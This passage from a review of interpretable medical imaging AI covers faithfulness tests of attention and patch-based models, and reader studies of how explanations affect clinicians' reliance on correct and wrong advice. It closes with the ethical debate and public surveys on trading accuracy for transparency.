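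Signed shares also helped to explain an error. The model had classified one infected tumour as free of HPV. The LRP map showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour, while the attention map showed neither. A pathologist found many immune cells at the border, which are a known sign of HPV.

### Keeping or removing the most attended patches

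A removal test can understate a patch's importance when the slide contains similar patches. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, therefore also ran the opposite test, keeping only the selected patches. The model should perform as well as before if those patches are sufficient, and worse without them if they are necessary. They also built a selector, GCE-MIL, that developers can add to an existing pooling model. It compares each patch with eight phrases such as "gland formation" and assigns the patch a gate value between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the selector for letting through more than about 5% of the patches.

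The table shows how the slide-level score changed, averaged over nine datasets.

| Selected patches | Keeping only these | Removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradient saliency | −0.063 | −0.042 |
| GCE-MIL's selection | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Keeping only the most attended patches lowered the model's performance by 0.078, while removing them lowered it only slightly. Duplicate evidence explains part of the second result but not the first. On breast slides from the BRACS collection, Li and Su found that 73% of slides contained at least two separate sets of eight patches, each sufficient to preserve the predicted class and nearly all of its probability. Removing one set leaves the other in place, so a small drop does not prove that the model ignored the removed patches.

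Li and Su trained GCE-MIL's classifier and selector together to rely on few patches. The drop of 0.176 in GCE-MIL's own results therefore shows that a model can learn to depend on a small, visible selection, but not that GCE-MIL can find the evidence an ordinary attention model was already using. The constraint did not appear to reduce accuracy. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every class equally, rose by 0.024 on average.

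CAR-MIL learns two sets of attention weights to show whether each patch supports the diagnosis or counts against it, which ordinary attention weights don't show. The first set produces the diagnosis. The second feeds the same classifier and is trained to stay close to the first while pushing the prediction away from the correct diagnosis. A patch supports the diagnosis if its weight is lower in the second set than in the first, and counts against it if its weight is higher.

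When Chraki and colleagues removed the most attended patches from an ordinary attention model's input, its confidence did not fall steadily. This can happen when the most attended patch counts against the diagnosis, as in the invented slide with three patches, because removing it makes the model more confident. CAR-MIL's confidence fell smoothly, but the two curves are not directly comparable, because Chraki and colleagues ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the gap between its two sets of weights and the ordinary model's patches by attention alone. Ranking the ordinary model's patches by their signed contributions might also have given a smooth curve.

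CAR-MIL was about as accurate as ordinary attention on most tasks. For breast cancer type, its AUROC was 0.955 or 0.950, depending on how training measured the distance between the two sets of weights, while ordinary attention's was 0.953. For TP53 mutations, CAR-MIL scored 0.764 or 0.781 and ordinary attention scored 0.740, a gain no larger than the spread between runs. An additive model in the same experiments trailed ordinary attention by 0.005 to 0.030 on four collections, also within the spread.

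A classifier can be highly accurate even when its attention map locates cancer poorly. TransMIL classified the Camelyon16 slides with an AUROC of 0.999, but when Chraki and colleagues used its attention to find the cancerous patches, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.28, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attention.

### How colour scales exaggerate attention

Attention weights on a slide add up to 1, so each is tiny, and software usually stretches them over the full colour range before displaying them:

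colour = (weight − lowest weight) / (highest weight − lowest weight)

Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches with weights between 0.0009 and 0.0011. If the map rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1, the lowest appears deep blue and the highest bright red. The red patch has only 22% more weight than the blue one, but the map looks highly selective.

Real attention can be almost this flat. Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis*, measured the smallest share of a slide's patches that together receive half of its attention. If all weights were equal, this would be 50%. The typical figure was 44.1% for ordinary attention pooling and 42.0% for the gated version, compared with 8.4% for CHIEF, a model pretrained on more than 60,000 slides. Attention was flattest for subtle targets such as gene mutations and more selective for visible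 differences such as lung cancer type. Each heatmap in the main figure has its own colour scale, so the colours show the pattern within a map but not its strength. The supplement includes versions on a shared scale.

The design of some networks forces the attention weights to be similar. Hashimoto and colleagues pass each raw attention score through a sigmoid before the softmax. The softmax receives only numbers between 0 and 1, so no patch can have more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another. On a slide with 10,000 patches, the largest possible weight is about 0.0003. Hashimoto and colleagues identify the highly attended patches by their raw scores, which have no such limit.

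Flat attention, which gives patches nearly equal weights, makes the model behave much like plain averaging. Over 31 tasks, Neidlinger and colleagues found similar mean AUROCs of 0.711 for attention, 0.723 for gated attention and 0.720 for averaging. When attention is flat, the patches differ mainly in their evidence, which an attention heatmap does not show.

### Whether training for better explanations costs accuracy

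Developers can add a penalty for poor explanations to the training objective. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, did this for seven chest findings, using DenseNet-121 and films on which radiologists had drawn boxes around each finding:

loss = classification error + α × (1 − share of the strongest half of the Grad-CAM map inside the boxes)

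They trained 224 models, covering eight versions of the loss and four values of α from 0.25 to 1. As α rose, median accuracy on the test films stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell gradually and the results became more spread out, so the penalty did more harm for some findings than for others. For fluid around the lung, the example they plot, peak validation accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with ordinary training.

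As α rose, more of the maps' total brightness fell inside the boxes, but a smaller share of the strongest half of their cells did. This is odd because the penalty is meant to raise that share. One possible reason is that the published formula counts each cell as either in the strongest half or not, and such a count provides no gradient for adjusting the weights during training.

Faruqui and Dubey call the improvement "spatial faithfulness", but overlap with a radiologist's box measures localisation. A penalty of this kind could even make a map less informative. Each cell in DenseNet-121's last layer draws on a wide area of the film, so the network in the thought experiment could carry information about the "R" marker into cells over the bones. The map would then satisfy a radiologist even though the model still relied on the marker. Faruqui and Dubey ran no deletion or marker test that could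 rule this out.

### What a transparent design guarantees

MedicalPatchNet scores each patch separately, so a marker can affect the prediction only through the scores of the patches that contain it. If the model relied on the markers in the thought experiment, its map would therefore have to show evidence there. Hense and colleagues call additive models "faithful by design" for a similar reason and left them out of the removal tests.

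Patch scores that add up exactly to the model's output still don't explain what produced each score. Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that the features within a patch "remain a black box". If the marker and the collarbone share a patch, the map cannot show which one raised the score. A shortcut that affects the whole film, such as one manufacturer's image processing, changes all the patches in a similar way and produces an even map that doesn't reveal the cause. Other designs have different gaps, such as leakage in concept bottlenecks. Few developers of prototype networks have tested whether the networks' explanations are faithful.

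In EAGLE, the slide model that Neidlinger and colleagues built, CHIEF selects 25 patches, a second encoder converts them to embeddings, and the model averages the embeddings with equal weight. A pathologist can therefore review all the tissue that went into the average. In a sample of colon cancer slides, 1% of the patches EAGLE selected were more than half covered by pen marks, compared with 15% of those selected by an attention-based model. Both encoders are opaque, though, and Neidlinger and colleagues caution that using few patches does not by itself make an explanation faithful.

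Researchers can still run deletion tests within one part of an image, and a patch-based design makes the results easier to interpret. In MedicalPatchNet, painting over the marker on an X-ray can change only the logit of the patch that contains it, so any change in the diagnosis must come from that patch.

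## Reader studies: what explanations do to clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still not change a clinician's decisions. Researchers test whether it does with reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with and without help from a model.

### How a reader study works

In a common design, clinicians judge cases alone, then with the model's prediction, then with the prediction and an explanation. Researchers compare the answers with a reference diagnosis. The change in accuracy from the first stage to the second measures the value of the prediction, and the change from the second to the third measures the value of the explanation. The difference between the first and third stages includes the effect of the prediction, so it doesn't measure the value of the explanation alone.

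Researchers can have every clinician work under all the conditions, which requires fewer people, but clinicians may get better with practice or remember cases. Randomly assigning each clinician to one condition avoids these problems but requires more people, because clinicians differ from one another.

Accuracy, time per case and reliance on wrong advice do not always improve together. The last is easy to overlook, because a model that is usually right can raise clinicians' average accuracy even if they accept all its mistakes.

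Wrong advice can make clinicians much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so these figures may not carry over to practice. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on chest X-rays, found that the rate of missed findings was 2.7% without AI and 20.7–33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality.

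When advice is either right or wrong, researchers can measure reliance by counting how often clinicians follow mistaken advice. For estimates on a scale, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, count a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's second estimate is closer to the model's than the first was.

- Reliance is appropriate if the clinician moves towards a model that was closer to the truth than the first estimate, or does not move towards one that was no closer.
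- Under-reliance means not moving towards a model that was closer to the truth.
- Over-reliance means moving towards a model that was no closer.

The size of the move is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first puts a pregnancy at 200 days, the model's estimate is 180, and the sonographer changes the answer to 187. The weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65.

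### The BagNet reader study

Djoumessi and colleagues tested whether their sparse BagNet helps ophthalmologists detect early diabetic retinopathy. Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience judged 60 retinal photographs in each of three tasks. Equal numbers of images showed no disease, mild disease and moderate disease. The ophthalmologists worked without AI in the first task, saw the model's prediction and confidence in the second, and also saw boxes drawn from its evidence map in the third.

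| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 0.611 | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Accuracy, healthy | 0.567 | 0.842 | 0.817 |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 0.483 | 0.617 | 0.733 |
| Seconds per image, all images | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Seconds, healthy | 15.8 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Seconds, mild disease | 15.2 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| Seconds, moderate disease | 13.8 | 11.7 | 10.1 |

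Accuracy rose by 17.5 points between the first task and the third, and the prediction alone accounts for 14.7 of them. The remaining 2.8 points are well within chance. (The paper's introduction gives 17.5% as the improvement for mild disease, but that is the figure for all images. For mild disease, the gain was 25 points.)

Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the boxes were most useful for difficult decisions, because only with the boxes were readers significantly more accurate on mild disease than when working alone. But the relevant comparison is between the second and third tasks, where correct answers on mild disease rose from 74 out of 120 to 88, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). Correct answers on healthy images fell from 101 to 98. The boxes may have helped readers find small lesions, or made them slightly more inclined to call any image diseased.

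The gain in speed is clearer. The prediction alone saved no time, but adding the boxes cut the average time by about a quarter, a highly significant difference. This is probably because readers no longer had to search the whole retina for tiny lesions. However, Djoumessi and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the tasks, so some of the gain could come from practice. The readers' confidence in their answers did not change significantly.

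The test images were unusually hard. Djoumessi and colleagues chose them so that the model was right on exactly 75%, compared with about 91% of its ordinary test images. Readers who copied the model on every image would have scored 0.750, about what readers scored when they saw its predictions. Two-thirds of the images showed disease, so calling every image diseased would have scored 0.667, more than the readers scored without the model.

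Neither form of help significantly affected accuracy on the images that the model had misclassified. Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the model's errors did no harm, but the study could have missed a real drop in accuracy. Six readers and 15 such images give only 90 answers per task, so the 95% margin of error on a difference between tasks is about 15 percentage points.

They also report that the boxes raised accuracy on the correctly classified images, with p below 0.0001. This is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the boxes did not change accuracy on the misclassified images, the overall rise of 2.8 points implies a rise of about 4 points on the correctly classified ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 270 answers per task.

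Three of the six readers co-wrote the paper and had also marked the lesions used to check the boxes. The researchers did not estimate how many readers and images they would need to detect an effect (a power calculation). They calculated confidence intervals as if all 360 answers in a task were independent, although six people gave those answers, so the results for other ophthalmologists are less certain than the intervals suggest.

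Readers got advice from the same BagNet in the second and third tasks, so the experiment tests whether showing an explanation helps. It does not test whether readers do better with a transparent model than with an opaque one, such as an ordinary ResNet-50, which might have made better predictions.

### Heatmaps and wrong advice

A much larger experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays and judged how likely each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease was to be a cause.

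Each participant judged two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the regions behind each prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

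The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0% without AI, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, participants who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point gain would make up less than two-thirds of the loss those models caused.

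The heatmaps did point to the wrong evidence, but seeing them did not reliably lead participants to reject the advice. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to ask why a pneumonia model had highlighted bone. The experiment tested only heatmaps, so other kinds of explanation could do better.

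Specialists did no better in a smaller randomised experiment. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to recognise five genetic syndromes from facial photographs. Each geneticist judged 18 photographs alone and then again with advice from a ResNet-50, which was wrong on six of them. Eighteen participants saw only its predictions, and 13 also saw saliency maps and a relevance score for the eyes, nose and mouth.

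| Change in accuracy after advice | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Model wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| All photographs | +5.6 points | +3.1 points |

The geneticists' performance fell sharply when the model was wrong. The averages over all photographs don't show this drop, and the explanations hardly changed it. The explanations may have made the geneticists more cautious, since the group that saw them lost more confidence after wrong advice, but with 31 people the difference could be due to chance. As in the BagNet study, both groups received advice from the same model.

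Inattention to the maps does not fully explain the problem. In a pilot study on mammograms, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists consulted the heatmap frequently, often before the suggestion itself. They still made an incorrect diagnosis 72% of the time when the suggestion was incorrect, and the correct diagnosis 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct. The explanations did not significantly change the size of their errors.

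### A prototype model for dating pregnancies

Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations from a transparent design, an adapted ProtoPNet that estimates the length of a pregnancy from an ultrasound image of the fetal head. The model assigns each image to one of 13 ranges, most of them about two weeks long. Because its 65 prototypes were too many for a person to read, they removed weak connections until four prototypes covered 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

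Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart.

| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Seconds per image | not comparable | 17.2 | 19.6 |

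The estimate helped significantly, but the explanation had no significant effect on anything in the last two columns. Nicolson and colleagues list the change in each participant's error, and the mean is an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. They normally date a pregnancy by measuring the head, and nobody had trained them to do it by eye.

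Individual results varied widely around the average. Six participants improved when they saw the prototypes, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved. But they gave this opinion after the last stage, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

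A possible reason is that the heatmaps and boxes, as one participant commented, "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another participant lost interest in the algorithm and stopped looking at its estimates. The first comment echoes an old objection to prototype networks, that two patches with similar embeddings may not look alike to a clinician. Developers rarely check for such problems in advance. None of the 68 studies of transparent imaging models that Chen and colleagues reviewed reported researching users' needs before building the model.

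### Reviews of accuracy and trust

Other reader studies give similarly mixed results. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) seem more positive in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models, and count a benefit in 23 of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions. However, some of these benefits come from comparisons with no AI at all. In one such study, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% alone to 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps added. The reviewers count this as a positive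 result, although the gain from adding the maps was not significant and, when the maps prompted surgeons to change their minds, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

Several of the more rigorous studies in the review found no benefit or some harm. In one, adding detail to a breast cancer model's explanations made 28 clinicians' diagnoses less accurate than they were with the simplest AI advice. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice uncritically. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

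Both studies with a positive result used formats that make clinicians compare alternatives. One gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues regard examples and named concepts as more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence is limited. The two positive studies had 10 and 16 clinicians, and the largest study of example-based explanations tested 118 non-experts. In another study, prototypes and concept scores raised six clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as right ones. The pregnancy study also found no clear benefit from prototypes.

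Many studies measure trust instead of decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five and did not change in three, and in the other two the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias, and some only asked clinicians for their opinions. The largest asked 295 physicians whether explanations would increase their trust.

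More trust is useful only if clinicians place it in the right predictions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust by 17.5% over AI advice alone. But the average trust rating was 6.95 when the model was confident and 6.96 when it was not, even though clinicians could see how certain it was. In one study that Rosenbacke and colleagues reviewed, clinicians were more inclined to accept explained recommendations but no better at spotting incorrect ones.

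However, the scoping review cites two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice appropriately lowered clinicians' trust in it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases with correct advice, so they could not test whether explanations affect over-reliance.

### Testing a transparent model against an opaque one

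No published study appears to have randomised clinicians between a transparent model and an opaque one, with each model giving its own predictions. A few come close, including two that compared explained with unexplained advice. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, then received advice from one of two systems, only one of which provided explanations. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compared "black box" and explained output for lung nodules in a quasi-experiment, a design without full randomisation.

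The missing comparison matters because the two models may differ in accuracy as well as in what they show clinicians. Suppose an opaque model is right on 90% of cases and a transparent one on 87%. If clinicians accept 95% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, they will be right on 88.5% of cases with the opaque model and 86.6% with the transparent one. If the transparent model's explanation helps them correct 60% of its wrong answers instead, they will be right on 90.5% of cases with it. Neither testing the models alone nor running a reader study with only one of them can show which of these will happen.

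A trial could settle this by assigning clinicians at random to four groups:

- the best available opaque model, with predictions only;
- the same opaque model, with a post hoc map;
- the transparent model, with predictions only;
- the transparent model, with its own explanation.

Comparing the two groups without explanations shows how a difference in the models' accuracy affects clinicians' decisions, and comparing the two groups with the transparent model shows what its explanation adds. A hospital choosing between products would care most about how the transparent model with its explanation compares with the better of the two opaque options. For that comparison, the researchers should set separate non-inferiority margins for sensitivity and specificity before the trial.

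The cases should come from consecutive patients at hospitals that supplied no training data, so that the models make mistakes at a realistic rate and on realistic cases. Some of those mistakes should involve shortcuts such as chest drains. For at least some cases, researchers would also need to record each clinician's answer before the advice appears, so that they can distinguish clinicians who followed a mistake from those who would have made it anyway.

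The trial could include another group in which the software withholds doubtful predictions instead of explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians. Withholding potentially harmful predictions reduced the damage from wrong advice overall but led clinicians to miss more cases. The new trial would therefore have to count missed disease separately from false alarms.

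Such a trial would have to be much larger than most reader studies. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had 10 clinicians in total. Suppose clinicians follow 40% of the opaque model's mistakes and 30% of the transparent model's. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 353 answers to wrong advice in each group if all the answers were independent. But one clinician's answers are likely to be correlated, because some clinicians are more trusting than others. If each clinician sees 20 mistakes and this correlation is 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1,023 answers per group, which would take 52 clinicians.

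## How much accuracy may be given up for transparency

A hospital that compares a transparent model with an opaque one needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy it would accept. The margin depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on what patients gain from transparency, so the hospital cannot derive it from statistics.

### Counting the extra errors

On the Kaggle images, the sparse BagNet that Djoumessi and colleagues built to detect diabetic retinopathy had an AUROC 0.031 lower than an ordinary ResNet-50's. The counts below show what that loss can mean in practice, applying each model's sensitivity and specificity to the test set of 1,838 diseased and 5,118 healthy images. The last column is a rough estimate for a BagNet that flags images more readily, assuming its scores follow a standard bell-curve pattern.

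| | BagNet | ResNet-50 | BagNet, lower threshold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.709 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| Specificity | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.945 |
| Diseased images missed | 535 | 432 | 432 |
| Healthy images flagged | 118 | 169 | 280 |

At the published thresholds, the BagNet misses about 103 more diseased images and raises about 51 fewer false alarms. These differences partly cancel out, so the two models' overall accuracy differs by less than one percentage point. But the two kinds of error are not equally harmful. On these images, the BagNet would be the better choice only if a false alarm did more than twice as much harm as a missed case.

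Screening programmes usually consider a missed case worse than a false alarm, because a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination. A miss is less serious here than in cancer screening, however, because the diseased images include mild retinopathy, which usually causes no symptoms and calls for monitoring and better control of blood sugar. A later screening may still catch it.

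Changing the threshold lets the hospital trade missed cases for false alarms, but it cannot eliminate the BagNet's loss of accuracy on these images. If the hospital lowered the BagNet's threshold until it missed no more cases than the ResNet, it would have about 110 more false alarms than with the ResNet.

The balance also depends on how common the disease is. About 26% of the test images were diseased. In a programme where 10% of images were diseased, the same sensitivities and specificities would mean 56 more missed cases and 90 fewer false alarms per 10,000 images.

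These counts describe the models working alone. Djoumessi and colleagues note that a person usually still has to check the output of current screening systems, and in their reader study the BagNet's boxes made that work about a quarter faster. A clinic could use the saved time to screen more people. This might find more disease than is missed because of the lower sensitivity, but nobody has measured whether it would.

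### The case for accuracy first

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for putting accuracy ahead of transparency. He points out that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors use such drugs because experience and trials show that they work.

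London adds that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. London therefore wants developers to test a model's reliability on a specific task, and regulators to limit its use to that task.

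London argues that choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", but only where there is no firm assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh that risk. A hospital could therefore still choose a readable model if it had good evidence that the model led to better care.

London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The prediction was correct for patients who receive standard care, which includes intensive care for those with asthma. The error would have been to use it to decide who could safely stay at home. London takes the case to show why each model needs a clearly defined use. But researchers discovered the problem because they could read the rule, and an ordinary accuracy test would have missed it. A trial might have revealed it, but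 only after some high-risk patients had been sent home.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam similarly recommend thorough validation, including on data from other sources, as a more direct way to make models safe than explaining their predictions. They argue that current explanation methods cannot reliably show whether an individual prediction is right, partly because clinicians have to guess what a highlighted region means. Their criticism is mainly of post hoc explanations, so it applies less strongly to designs whose displayed parts produce the prediction, although clinicians using BagNets or prototype networks still have to guess what a highlighted region means.

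Explanations can also create new errors. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, and transparent models carry the same risk.

### The reply that benefit depends on use

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate model helps patients only if clinicians use its output well. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts in the field and when users find the program opaque. A less accurate model could therefore do more good if clinicians were more willing to follow it.

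A transparent model that is less accurate than an opaque one could still help clinicians find more cancers if they adopted its answers often enough. Suppose clinicians alone find 70 of 100 cancers, an opaque model finds 90 and a transparent one finds 85. If clinicians adopt the opaque model's answer in a random half of cases, they find 80 cancers on average. To find more with the transparent model, they would have to adopt its answer in more than two-thirds of cases.

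Hatherley and colleagues also argue that some clinicians do not need the highest possible accuracy. They cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted a model only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. This argument is weaker for cancers the model fails to mark, because the pathologist may not look at those areas.

They also say that even if clinicians' preference for readable models is a prejudice, developers may have to respect it, because a model has no benefit if nobody uses it. They accept that opaque models could bring substantial benefits. They object only to always ranking accuracy above interpretability, which they argue could itself be a lethal prejudice.

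The evidence for Hatherley and colleagues' claim about use is limited. In the reader studies, explanations rarely stopped clinicians from following wrong advice, and prototypes did not significantly help the sonographers who underused good advice. Hatherley and colleagues have shown that a less accurate model could lead to better care, but not that any existing model does.

### Grote's comparison of three strategies

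Grote compares three responses to opacity by how well they help establish that a model will work in new places and help clinicians make good decisions with it.

London holds a version of reliabilism, the view that trust in a model should rest on evidence of its reliability, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Grote mainly objects that a drug's effects usually carry over to new hospitals better than a model's performance does. For example, a model that had outperformed eye specialists during development could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Clinicians also cannot tell from a model's good average performance whether to trust its prediction for a particular patient.

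Durán and Jongsma propose a broader version that also counts robustness tests, a model's track record and expert knowledge. Grote considers this promising but too vague, because they do not say how accurate or robust a medical model has to be.

Grote finds post hoc explanations useful for detecting obvious shortcuts, such as reliance on a text marker. But each saliency map covers a single image and gives little idea of how the model behaves overall. More explanations may not help busy clinicians either, since the extra information can make errors harder to notice.

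Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, hoping that simpler structures and built-in medical knowledge will make performance more stable across hospitals. If such a model is less accurate, Grote says, the choice may depend on values, and Grote would choose a well-understood, stable model over one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

Whether transparent models are more stable is an empirical question. Later results for IAIA-BL, the breast-mass model Grote used as a case study, gave little support for the idea. Its AUROC for malignancy fell at Emory about as much as the opaque model's did. A hospital would therefore need to validate a transparent model as thoroughly as an opaque one.

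### What evidence can settle

Much of this dispute concerns facts that researchers can test, such as how much accuracy a design loses on a given task, how well it performs at new hospitals and whether clinicians make better decisions with it. The last of these has the least evidence so far.

Evidence cannot settle how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed case, or whether doctors owe patients a reason for a diagnosis when giving one does not improve their health.

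The two sides also disagree about what to do until better evidence arrives. London would require proof of a benefit before a hospital accepts a less accurate model. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model can match them. For the Kaggle images, London's rule favours the ResNet until someone shows that the BagNet's map helps patients enough to make up for the missed cases. Rudin's rule would exclude the ResNet for now, because the BagNet's lower score does not prove that every interpretable model would fall short.

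A hospital can decide how much accuracy it would give up for each disease before it sees the results. It could, for example, accept at most 10 more missed cases per 1,000 patients with the disease, and then consider what benefits the model would bring. The BagNet's 56 per 1,000 on the Kaggle images would exceed that limit at the published threshold.

### What patients and the public prefer

Most members of the public chose accuracy in the study that put the choice to them most directly. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the evidence. They then chose between three systems:

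- one less accurate than human experts, with a full explanation;
- one as accurate as experts, with a partial explanation;
- one more accurate than experts, with no explanation.

| Scenario | Jurors choosing the most accurate system (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 31 (86%) |
| Matching kidneys for transplant | 33 (92%) |
| Selecting job applicants | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 8 (22%) |

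Jurors said that an accurate diagnosis saves lives and that an explanation matters less. They found explanations more useful in recruitment and criminal justice, where people could learn from them or challenge a biased decision. Even so, an explanation was at least fairly important to 10 of the 36 jurors for a stroke diagnosis and to 13 for a kidney match.

The vote does not show how much accuracy the jurors would give up. The organisers chose the accuracy levels to make the options clearly different, and the fully explained system was worse than a human expert. A juror who rejected it might still accept a transparent model slightly less accurate than an opaque one but better than a doctor. The witnesses may also have influenced the result. In the health scenarios they included a stroke support worker and a patient waiting for a kidney, while in the other scenarios they were people who would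 use the systems.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, found a weaker preference in the same direction. Across seven studies with 2,475 participants, people rated interpretability as important even for accurate systems. In two studies, participants had to place a slider between "completely accurate" but unexplainable and "completely explainable" but inaccurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and slightly more when the stakes were high. The scenarios included allocating vaccines and choosing job applicants, but not diagnosing disease. The instructions also described accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made accuracy more attractive.

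Dermatology patients, by contrast, gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy in surveys by Haggenmüller and colleagues, which *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes. The researchers used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between invented products and their choices reveal how much each feature matters to them. Explainability received 26.6% of the weight and accuracy 20.6%. Among patients who had used AI before, the figures were 29.5% and 16.0%. About 42% of patients said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor the doctor could trace its decision.

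These results need not contradict the juries. In conjoint analysis, a feature's weight depends on how much it varies among the options shown. If all the products are fairly accurate, accuracy will hardly affect people's choices, even if they would refuse an inaccurate one. The jurors, by contrast, faced a large difference in accuracy. The method has other limits. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), a conjoint survey in Singapore, cautions that hypothetical choices may differ from real ones and that people may simplify a complicated comparison.

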